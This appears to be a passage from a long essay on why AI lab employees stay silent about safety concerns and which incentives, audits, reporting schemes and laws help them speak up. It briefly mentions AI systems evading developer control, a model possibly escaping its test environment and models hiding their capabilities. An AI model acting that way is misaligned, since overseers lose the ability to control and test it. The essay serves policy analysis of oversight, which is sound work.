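OpenAI also reportedly uses a version of ChatGPT to trace leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relies on The Information. When a news article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, security staff give the text to this version, which can search company documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. It finds files or channels containing the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

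Such a tool can deter people even if it never identifies a leaker. Suppose the researcher with $2 million at risk thinks an anonymous tip to a journalist has a 2% chance of costing her the shares. Her expected loss is $40,000, less than the $100,000 that speaking is worth to her, so she sends the tip. If she hears about the tool and raises her estimate to 10%, her expected loss becomes $200,000 and she keeps quiet. Narrow access to a document makes a tip riskier for everyone who had it. If only eight people had seen the document, a single tip would put seven innocent colleagues under suspicion.

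Some insiders take the risk anyway. AIWI found sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which people at AI and large technology companies anonymously raised concerns through journalists. Six involved OpenAI. The count of cases cannot show how many others decided not to speak.

### Careers, visas and scarce skills

Even an employee without shares has more to lose than the rule's first row suggests. AIWI tracked six whistleblowers who gave their names. Three founded organisations that work to hold AI companies accountable, and one still works for the company he criticised. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed. Six well-known people are a poor guide to what usually happens to whistleblowers, especially since those whose warnings achieved nothing are less likely to become well known.

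Some employees would also have to leave the country. A foreign researcher in the United States on an H-1B visa, which ties her to a sponsoring employer, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find a new sponsor or change her status. For her, *L* may include taking her children out of school and moving them abroad, which money only partly makes up for.

The damage to an employee's reputation depends on how she speaks out and how the company describes her. Safety work involves access to confidential models and results, so an employer may hesitate to hire someone whose last lab accused her of a breach of trust, even if she disputes it. She also has only a handful of frontier labs to apply to.

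On the other hand, few workers are in greater demand than AI lab staff. OpenAI advertises salaries above $500,000 for some technical jobs, and Meta offered some top researchers packages worth $300 million. If a researcher can find an equally good job within a month, she loses little by leaving except her unvested shares, which a new employer might replace. By this argument, leading AI researchers should be freer to speak than most employees.

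That is probably true if she leaves quietly, but a competitor that wants her skills may not want someone who has published her last employer's test results. Even leaving seems less attractive than the argument implies. According to Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, told CNN that very few people leave Anthropic, because they know what they would be giving up.

Not all insiders have scarce skills. In May 2024, Anthropic advertised for an administrator to manage its leaders' calendars and expenses for $140,000 to $190,000 a year, with shares as "a major component of the total compensation". Someone in that job may learn which warnings reached the leaders and when. She would struggle to find similar pay elsewhere, so she may be less free to speak than the researcher who wrote the warning.

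### Paying risk evaluators in cash

A lab could remove part of the conflict of interest by paying risk evaluators, the people who judge whether a model is safe to release, in cash instead of shares, so that they wouldn't lose money by recommending a delay. This would cost a large lab relatively little. If 50 evaluators each received $600,000 a year in shares, replacing them with cash would cost $30 million a year, while Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

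One objection to paying evaluators in cash instead of shares is that an evaluator with shares is more persuasive when she raises an alarm, because everyone can see that it costs her money. Colleagues may also listen more readily to someone with the same financial stake as theirs than to a salaried inspector. Supporters of cash pay answer that a lab should act on the test result, whoever reported it and whatever it cost her. They are right, but the research on auditors found that managers do respond to who delivers the message. The objection also assumes that the evaluator has already recognised the danger. If shares make her less likely to recognise it, she will raise fewer alarms.

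Paying evaluators in cash instead of equity could also make them harder to recruit. The options that Anthropic granted in 2024 had an average exercise price of $1.30, and each was worth more than $80 at the listing price. An evaluator who had taken cash instead would have ended up far less wealthy than colleagues in similar jobs. Nobody could have been sure of this in 2024, and cash would have been the better choice if the company had failed. But a lab that offers its evaluators worse prospects than its other researchers may not attract the best people. Moving between the two kinds of job would also become harder.

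Paying evaluators in cash rather than shares would leave other conflicts of interest in place. An evaluator would still need her job, and a cash bonus tied to launches would again give her a financial reason to favour them. The executives she advises would also keep their shares. At a valuation above $1.5 trillion, each Anthropic founder's stake could be worth between $27 billion and $29 billion. Extending the rule to everyone who can approve a launch would therefore do more good, but founders are unlikely to give up their ownership.

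Changing how evaluators are paid also does not affect the shares they already own. Even if Anthropic started paying them in cash tomorrow, the lock-up would still require them to keep more than half of those shares until at least the spring of 2027. To avoid the conflict of interest, Anthropic would have to let them sell earlier than their colleagues, or give them work in the meantime that does not affect the share price.

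## Belief in the mission as a reason to stay quiet

Even an evaluator who owns no shares may keep a worrying test result to herself, because she believes that criticising her lab would make the world less safe. Her reasoning might go like this:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not our lab does.
2. Our lab is more careful than its rivals.
3. The world is therefore safer if our lab stays ahead.
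4. Public criticism and delays weaken our lead.
5. Staff should therefore keep their concerns inside the lab, or drop them.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team and resigned in about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that people who think Anthropic will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier for them to justify compromises on safety. An employee who stays quiet for the sake of the mission thinks she is doing the right thing, so she has less reason to reconsider than one who stays quiet to protect her shares and may feel guilty about it.

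### What a lead is worth

Suppose a careful lab is racing a careless rival. The chance of disaster is *a* if the careful lab builds very powerful AI first and *b* if the rival does. If *p* is the chance that the careful lab wins, the overall risk is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Raising *p* by Δ*p* lowers the risk by Δ*p* × (*b* − *a*), so a lead is worth more when the difference in how careful the labs are is larger.

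The figures below are invented.

| What happens | Chance the careful lab wins | Risk if it wins | Risk if the rival wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff say nothing | 50% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Staff criticise the lab publicly and nothing changes | 45% | 10% | 20% | 15.5% |
| Staff criticise the lab publicly and it fixes a fault | 45% | 8% | 20% | 14.6% |
| The lab hurries to get ahead and the rival hurries too | 60% | 12% | 22% | 16% |

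Criticism that gets a fault fixed makes the world safer, even though it makes the careful lab more likely to lose. Criticism that achieves nothing makes the world slightly less safe, as the argument for silence predicts. Hurrying improves the careful lab's chances but raises the overall risk because both labs take less care.

Even if all the premises are true, they show only that public criticism has a downside, not that staff should always keep quiet. That downside is a good reason to try internal channels first, but a much weaker reason to drop a concern altogether, because a lab stays more careful than its rivals only if somebody points out its faults. And if a warning leads to rules for every lab, the careful one may keep its whole lead.

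### Testing the premises

When someone on the forum LessWrong told Mikhail Samin, who writes about AI safety, that very powerful AI was coming whether he liked it or not, he replied, "Nope." He also asked what good it would do for Anthropic to build a system that kills everyone a little before OpenAI would have. If the chance of that outcome is close to 100% whichever company gets there first, a lead is worth almost nothing.

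Staff can also help make the prediction of inevitability come true. If the people who best understand the danger say nothing because they think nobody can stop it, governments and voters have less reason to try. Even if somebody will eventually build such a system, the timing matters, because an extra five years would give researchers time to find out how to control it.

Defenders of working at a frontier lab argue that if everyone worried about AI refused to work at one, less worried people would do the work instead, and progress would slow only a little. This is a reasonable argument for taking the job, but not for keeping quiet once there, because an employee who never voices her worries has much the same effect on the lab as one who has none.

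Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by pushing the frontier, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese developers through distillation (training one model on another's answers). If he is right, the last row of the table describes the real world better than the first. His claim is hard to test because nobody can observe how fast the race would have gone without Anthropic.

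The belief that one's own lab is the most careful deserves particular suspicion, because staff at several labs can hold it at once and most of them must be wrong. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with a pledge to emphasise safety more than competitors did, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. People tend to join the lab they trust most, and then see their colleagues' good intentions every day but mostly hear about rivals through the press and gossip.

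There is real evidence in Anthropic's favour. Zarkesh credits it with several sacrifices, including letting outside evaluators work inside the company, delaying its next big training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. But its rivals have changed too. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text, without any assurance that competitors would do the same. Labs normally guard these figures, and Zarkesh calls the disclosure an olive branch, though he allows that OpenAI may want limits based on this measure because they would suit it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called racing towards AI that builds its own successors risky, and Fortune (2026) reports that he favours both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Such statements are easy to make, but together with the disclosure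 they suggest that Anthropic and its rivals differ less in how careful they are than an Anthropic employee might assume.

It is also uncertain how much public criticism weakens a lab's lead. Jacob Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction were about as damaging as staff criticism gets, yet Anthropic listed its shares ten weeks later. It might have raised more money without them. But a lab whose staff can speak openly may recruit careful people more easily, which would strengthen it. Delays probably weaken a lead more than criticism does, since a competitor can use the time to catch up.

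### What people say after leaving

Zarkesh says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. He adds that it removed a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Each change may have been a sensible response to events, but he was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind.

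Zarkesh also thinks this strategy gives staff a reason to believe the worst of competitors, especially Sam Altman. Anthropic justifies its speed partly by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead, so its staff's work becomes harder to defend as their opinion of OpenAI improves. The formula for the value of a lead gives the same result, because a lead is worth less as *b* − *a* shrinks. Zarkesh writes that people who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. He had doubts before he resigned, but he writes, "I didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left."

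His account is valuable because people seldom admit to this kind of bias. But it is one person's memory of his own thinking, and other things changed when he left. Over three months he had hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, safety researchers and journalists, so he may have changed his mind because he learned new facts. He may also have picked up the biases of his new company, or want to feel that leaving was right. A grudge is less likely, since he praises Anthropic's leaders and says he is confident that Dario Amodei cares deeply about the world.

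Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left on 9 February 2026. In the letter he reprinted as *Why I Left Anthropic*, he told colleagues he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He had seen this in himself, in wider society and in the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not name a specific decision or say who applied the pressure.

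Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, calls the letter "painfully devoid of specifics" and notes that resignation letters in the AI industry often advertise the writer or a new start-up. Sharma, however, said he hoped to study poetry, so he was unlikely to profit from the letter. A footnote gives a reason for the vagueness. He had discussed the pressures in two internal documents, one of them about transparency and accountability, but confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them. The letter is good evidence that a senior safety researcher felt these pressures, but readers cannot tell whether they ever led to an unsafe decision.

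In the same week, researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Global News quotes her as writing that she once believed she could help the people building AI "get ahead of the problems it would create". She had slowly concluded that OpenAI no longer asked the questions she had joined to help answer. Anthropic's staff are evidently not alone in hoping to do good from inside.

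### Saving one's influence

An employee may also stay quiet because she wants to keep her influence for a more important issue. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist at the US State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, saw many officials reason this way about the Vietnam War. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) calls this the "effectiveness" trap. An official who objects too often loses influence with powerful people, so officials give way on today's issue to be effective on a later one. The same reasoning stops them from resigning, because they would have no influence outside government. Thomson noticed that even rich and famous men near the end of their careers kept silent for this reason.

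Saving influence can be sensible. Suppose a researcher has a 30% chance of winning today's dispute if she speaks up, but doing so would annoy her managers and cut her chance of winning a later dispute, five times as important, from 40% to 30%. If today's dispute is worth 1, speaking up gains her 0.3 on average and loses her 0.5 (0.1 × 5), so she should wait.

This assumes that the later dispute will certainly come and that she will certainly speak when it does. If there is an 80% chance that it comes while she still works there, and a 50% chance that she then speaks, the expected loss from speaking today falls to 0.2 and she should speak now. Her chance of speaking later may well be low, because she can always save herself for a bigger dispute. A researcher who has kept quiet for three years has also had no practice at objecting, and her managers have no record of her being right.

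Thomson also saw officials who doubted the war being used to defend it. One such colleague spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations for the war, drafting replies to important critics and meeting delegations of clergymen and Quakers. Officials thought doubters were best able to calm other doubters. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title. A worried AI researcher who stays at her lab may similarly make it look more trustworthy to outsiders than it is, even if she changes none of its decisions.

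Staying can still do some good. Thomson concedes that the Vietnam War might have escalated faster if George Ball, the most senior doubter, had kept silent or left earlier. A researcher who wants to save her influence can guard against the trap by writing down which dispute she is saving it for, because if she cannot name one, she is probably just staying quiet.

### Bending rules for the organisation's sake

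Research on ordinary companies gives some idea of what people will do for an employer they believe in. Umphress and Bingham (2011), in *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons*, use the term unethical pro-organisational behaviour for unethical acts by employees who mean to benefit their organisation or its members. An example would be an engineer leaving the double dose out of a report to hospitals to protect her company. In the standard questionnaire, researchers ask people whether they would withhold negative information about their company's products from customers if it would help the company.

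Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, expected that people who identified strongly with their employer would do more unethical things on its behalf. Their two field studies supported this only for people who also believed strongly in returning favours. According to KSL's *Professor*, believing in the company's mission did not seem to be enough unless employees also felt that they owed the company something for treating them well.

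AI labs give their staff reasons to feel indebted, including generous pay and, in Sharma's account of Anthropic, considerable kindness. Competition also seems to matter. In later surveys and imagined scenarios in China and the United States, people who identified with their organisation found it easier to excuse unethical acts on its behalf, especially when they saw it as competing with others. If this holds at AI labs, staff are most likely to excuse a lapse when they think a dangerous rival is close behind.

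However, loyalty may not be the main motive. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024) combined earlier results to compare two explanations for unethical behaviour meant to benefit an employer, a wish to help the employer and self-interest. The behaviour had an average correlation of 0.09 with traits and attitudes linked to helping, and 0.33 with those linked to self-interest. Roughly, the first kind accounts for under 1% of the variation and the second for about 11%. A separate review of 67 samples found that employees who identify more with their organisation tend to engage in more of this behaviour, so belief in the organisation probably plays some part. But an employee who says she kept quiet for the mission may also have been protecting her career, perhaps without realising it.

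Another possible explanation is moral licensing, the idea that people who have recently done something good feel freer to do something bad. A researcher who has turned down better-paid work to make AI safer, or pledged most of her shares to charity, might feel that she has done her duty and stay quiet about a problem.

In a 2009 experiment, Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin had students write about themselves using flattering, neutral or unflattering words, then invited them to give to charity. Those who used flattering words gave $1.07 on average, compared with $2.71 after neutral words and $5.30 after unflattering ones. Irene Blanken and colleagues tried three times to repeat the result, with 105, 150 and 940 participants, and failed each time. In 2015 Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies of moral licensing and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. But studies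 that find nothing often go unpublished. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this in 2019, one method reduced the effect to 0.18 and another to about zero.

Moral licensing may therefore be real but small, and these experiments concern minor good deeds followed by minor lapses. Someone who has spent ten years on AI safety may feel that this work obliges them to speak up more than it excuses them for staying quiet. Without better evidence, licensing is a poor explanation for a lab employee's silence.

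### The dispute over trust in Anthropic's leaders

In November 2025, Samin published a long case for trusting Anthropic's leaders less. He reported that early investors and others had left conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said pushed that frontier. Samin also accused the company of quietly weakening its safety policy and lobbying against strong regulation. He added that some of its severance agreements had barred people from criticising the company and from disclosing that restriction. By his account, Anthropic addressed the problem only in July 2024, two months after the scandal over similar terms at OpenAI.

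A forum member recalled asking several Anthropic employees at a party about the company's supposed promise not to push the frontier. Some said it had been a strategic priority at the time and never an explicit commitment. The group agreed the misunderstanding was a bit strange, but nobody knew what had happened, and the conversation moved on. The forum member later regretted letting the subject drop.

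Samin's critics objected more to his conclusions than to his list of events. One AI researcher, who disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, thought the post was written to lower trust in Anthropic rather than to find out what was happening there. He argued that leaders sometimes have to change their minds, and that "untrustworthy" means little unless the critic says what standard other labs or companies meet. Samin asked him to point to specific unfair passages. Another reader answered that Anthropic had made explicit statements and then gone against them, so people deciding whether to rely on its next promise did not need to know its motives.

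One commenter suggested that staff had probably heard good explanations for each incident that outsiders had not. Anthropic's leaders might be pursuing the mission as well as they can, in which case the explanations are true. Or they might have drifted from it and be using their persuasive skill and greater knowledge to reassure staff. Employees would hear convincing explanations either way, so they can't learn much from how convincing an explanation is. Samin said this was not his own argument.

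Another commenter thought deliberate deception very unlikely, partly because Anthropic employs many people who had left OpenAI in protest at such conduct and would be hard to fool. The commenter saw a more likely danger in well-meaning leaders who hold biased beliefs, report events selectively without feeling dishonest, or let things slip. This explanation fits Zarkesh's letter better than a conspiracy does. If it is correct, staff who rightly trust their leaders' intentions can still be wrong to trust their judgement.

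### Telling a biased insider from a better-informed one

An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 replied to a similar critical essay that he strongly disagreed with its claims and had detailed views based partly on non-public information. An outsider cannot tell from this whether he knows something that would answer the criticism or has spent too long among people who share his outlook, and he may not be able to tell either. Zarkesh found biases particularly hard to recognise when intelligent, well-intentioned colleagues shared them.

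One way to test whether an employee really knows more than outsiders is to look at her predictions. If she does, she should be better at forecasting things that outsiders can later check, such as whether the lab will keep a particular promise. Suppose she gives each of twenty independent promises a 90% chance of lasting the year. She should expect about 18 to last. If only 12 do, she has been too trusting, because a result that bad would have less than a one in a thousand chance of happening if her estimates were right.

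A lab could also test whether its staff judge rivals by a different standard. It could describe a real decision, such as releasing a model after a borderline test result, and tell half the staff that their own lab made it and the other half that a competitor did. If the second group rates the decision as much more reckless, the difference cannot come from private knowledge about the decision, because both groups read the same description. It might still come from justified beliefs about how each lab usually behaves, so the description should include every safeguard in place.

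A simpler check, which an employee can do alone, is to ask whether her private information usually makes the company look better or worse. If it always makes the company look better, she may be hearing only a selection of the facts. Outsiders complain most about the incidents that look worst, so the full story will often be more reassuring than the public one. But somebody with real access should also know of some problems that outsiders have missed. For example, after reading Anthropic's internal report, METR's reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

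The most practical test is for an employee to write down in advance what would make her leave or speak out. One question Samin suggested for Anthropic's staff was whether they could specify such evidence beforehand. The employee who joined in 2021 had already done this. He said he would quit if he came to think Anthropic was bad for the world overall, if he lost confidence in its leaders' integrity, or if it abolished the trust that appoints a majority of its board and did not put a good replacement in place. He would also leave if the company severely or wilfully violated its safety policy, or misled the public about it. He had resolved not to count his pay or his pledged donations as reasons to stay or keep silent.

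Such conditions are less useful if they depend on the judgement that may be biased. Someone who reasons her way to thinking well of her lab will not conclude that it is bad for the world, so a condition that she leave if it is bad for the world will not make her leave. It is much easier to check whether the trust still exists.

Anthropic's revision of its safety policy in 2026 exposed another weakness. A critic said the company was always likely to change the policy once it became too burdensome, and asked the employee why weakening it did not count as violating it. He replied that updating a policy is completely different from violating it, and that he thought the new version was better for safety because following the old one would not have led to good outcomes. His examples of violations included knowingly putting misleading content in a risk report and retaliating against someone who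 reported a breach.

He may be right about the new policy, but a condition tied to a document the company can rewrite protects an employee only until the company rewrites it. She would do better to copy out the promises that matter to her and decide beforehand what she will do if the company withdraws one, even if it does so openly and with good arguments. She need not resign automatically, because circumstances change. She could instead commit to explaining her decision in writing to someone outside the lab who has kept a copy of her original list.

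## Which measures help insiders notice and report

An employee who has written down what would make her speak out still has to notice when it happens. She then needs to tell someone who can act on it and will not punish her. Hotlines and legal protection, the measures that campaigners and lawmakers propose most often, address only reporting, not noticing.

Suppose the pump company's staff recognise only 20% of dangerous faults as dangerous, while each of the other five steps between a warning sign and a remedy succeeds 80% of the time. The company would then fix about 6.6% of its dangerous faults. A perfect whistleblower law, under which everyone who recognised a danger reported it, would raise that to only 8.2%. An outside reviewer who independently recognised half the faults would instead raise it to about 20%, because she and the staff would recognise 60% between them.

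| Measure | Does it help people notice? | Does it help people report? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Yes | Partly, because a reviewer depends less on the company |
| Imagining in advance that a project has failed | Probably | Yes, because everyone has to name a problem |
| Near-miss reporting | Yes, if someone compares the reports | Yes |
| Payments to whistleblowers | Slightly, by giving people a reason to look | Yes |
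| Legal protection | No | Yes |
| An internal hotline | No | Yes, if staff trust it |

### Reviewers with nothing to gain

In many industries, a company chooses and pays the auditor who inspects it. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative in a two-year experiment, published in 2013, with several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers chose about half the factories at random, assigned their auditors by lot, and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had other people recheck some readings, and later added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

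The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether an AI model is hiding what it can do. But the result is strong evidence that outside auditors are not independent if the company they audit chooses and pays them. An outside reviewer of an AI lab also needs the raw records, which METR did not have for its October review of Anthropic's risk report.

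AI companies promise little independent checking in their written safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and most scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less than it has promised.

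A draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require outside audits of the largest developers twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking its rules (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the Gujarat result carries over, who chooses and pays the auditors will matter at least as much as how often they audit.

Staff with no stake in the result could do some of this work inside a lab, but even evaluators paid in cash rather than equity would work for the people whose launch they were judging.

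### Imagining failure and planting faults

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised a cheaper exercise, the premortem, in 2007. Before a project starts, its leader asks the team to imagine that the project has failed badly, and each person writes down why. An engineer who would otherwise feel disloyal saying that the team's drug pump might overdose a patient can say so in a premortem, because her manager has asked what could go wrong.

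A 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell and colleagues examined the explanations people produced when they imagined that an event had already happened, but not whether those explanations were right. Klein therefore overstated the finding when he cited it as evidence that this exercise makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for an event. In a 2010 experiment, Klein and two colleagues found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic more than listing its pros and cons did, but lower confidence is useful only if people were overconfident in the plan. The best support for premortems is indirect. In the simulated lawsuit, listing the weaknesses in one's own case greatly reduced bias, whereas paying people for accuracy had not.

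A premortem can only draw on what the team already knows or can imagine. It might have led the pump company's three teams to combine their facts, but only if all three had taken part.

Companies can also measure how much their staff miss by planting faults. Airports do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Rare dangers probably need such tests. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A lab could put a known bad result into a batch of test logs and count how many reviewers flagged it. Reviewers would need to know that this happens from time to time, and someone would have to remove the false result before it affected a real decision.

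### Near-miss reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

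The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes a mistake or hazard and gives a name and contact details.
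2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the person for more detail.
3. They remove everything that could identify the person and return the slip bearing the name.
4. They alert the FAA or an airline to urgent hazards and put reports in a public database.
5. If the FAA later finds that the person broke a rule, it waives the penalty, provided that the person reported within ten days, had not acted deliberately and had no other violation in the past five years. Accidents and crimes do not qualify.

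The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. It is designed to reduce the fear of reporting by protecting people who report from punishment. It also helps people notice problems, because an analyst who reads reports from many airlines can see that several crews have misread the same chart, while each crew may think it was their own slip.

This volume of reports is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes under the right conditions, but not that the reports prevent crashes. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. The number of reports also does not measure how common a mistake is, because people choose whether to report and have more reason to report when they expect to be caught.

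*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a system for reporting harm from AI models after their release. If a similar system covered near misses inside labs, keeping reporters anonymous would be harder than in aviation. Hundreds of thousands of people hold American pilot's licences, so an unnamed report could have come from almost any of them. A report about an unusual training method might identify one team at one lab. Analysts would have to remove so much detail to protect the reporter and the lab's secrets that other labs might learn little from it. They could still pass on simple lessons, such as checking that a test environment described as sealed has no internet access.

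### Thirty people who spoke

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what motivated whistleblowers in other industries. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases dated from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. Fraud and safety violations were the most common kinds of wrongdoing. For each case, they spent 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews and news reports to fill in 58 data fields.

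Their results are often ranges because some facts were missing. The lower figure counts all unknown cases as "no", and the upper figure counts them as "yes".

| What Beri and Baker recorded | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly a moral motive | At least 87% |
| A grudge | At least 33% |
| A financial motive | 27% |
| Faced social pressure not to report | 47–77% |
| Feared retaliation | 43–83% |
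| Doubted that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |

Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation and half outside it. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Retaliation included harassment and dismissal, and four people received death threats. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them were identified anyway.

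Beri and Baker acknowledge that their cases are few and famous, and that everyone in them reported successfully. Anonymous tips that regulators handle quietly rarely make the news, so the true share of anonymous reports is probably higher than in their sample. The more serious problem is that they have no comparison with people who kept quiet. If 87% of those people also had moral qualms, conscience doesn't explain who speaks up. To compensate, Beri and Baker noted what they could find about colleagues who had stayed silent, but this was too sparse to publish.

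The study also provides almost no evidence about how insiders come to recognise a danger, or how many never do, because at least 90% of the whistleblowers fully understood the general nature of the wrongdoing.

### The law in December 2026

No general federal law protects American whistleblowers in private companies. They rely on state laws and on federal laws for particular industries, such as railways and food. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the most important of these laws for AI lab staff is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. It protects employees who report a breach of any law to the government or within the company.

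California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its whistleblower section covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model helping with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them monthly on the status of their reports, and tell directors about reports every quarter.

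| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Breaches of any law | In force |
| California SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage critical risks | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | In force |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees and some contractors | Breaches of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | In force |
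| EU AI Act, Article 87 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses and substantial and specific dangers | Proposed |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower section, but it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. An employee who discloses that her lab hid such an incident would be reporting a breach of law, so the state's ordinary whistleblower law should cover her.

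In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. Digital Magazin's *Whistleblower & KI-Sicherheit* explains that the employer then has to prove that a dismissal or pay cut was unrelated to the report. A later law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Hunton's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* lists no change to the start date for whistleblower protection. Protection has therefore begun, but some of the duties whose breach an employee might want to report do not yet apply.

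Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

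### Dangers that break no law

LawAI gives the example of an employee whose tests show that a model, with a little manipulation, is very effective at helping someone make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. If the release breaks no law, section 1102.5 does not protect the employee who tells the government. SB 53 now covers many such cases, but it probably would not cover a model that is equally good at planning attacks with conventional explosives, because those are not on the law's list of weapons.

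The break-in at Hugging Face raises the same difficulty. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether an employee would have had any protection if she had foreseen that the model might escape its test environment and had warned the government. The proposed federal Act would close much of this gap by covering warnings about substantial and specific dangers, whether or not anyone has broken a law. New York and Illinois already use that standard, and federal law has applied it to government employees for decades, so courts have experience with it.

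Trade secret law widens the gap. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law could therefore keep her job under New York law but still be sued over trade secrets in the evidence she handed in.

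There are good reasons not to protect every disclosure. LawAI points out that a law that did so would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff, and could protect someone who published details that helped others copy a dangerous ability. A government office that receives reports securely would reduce both risks, but it would not help people who go to journalists. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, want much stronger protection, but even they do not recommend that American law cover public disclosure, because doing so would be unprecedented.

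SB 53 makes a lab liable for breaking its own safety framework, which gives staff more to report. But Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and that frameworks often use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Such wording makes it hard for an employee to show that her lab broke a commitment. Clearer frameworks would help her recognise a failure and protect her legally when she reports it.

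### Paying whistleblowers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Beri and Baker recommend something similar for AI. Their cases offer little evidence for this, since only four of the 30 people used a process that could have paid them. But Beri and Baker also cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report.

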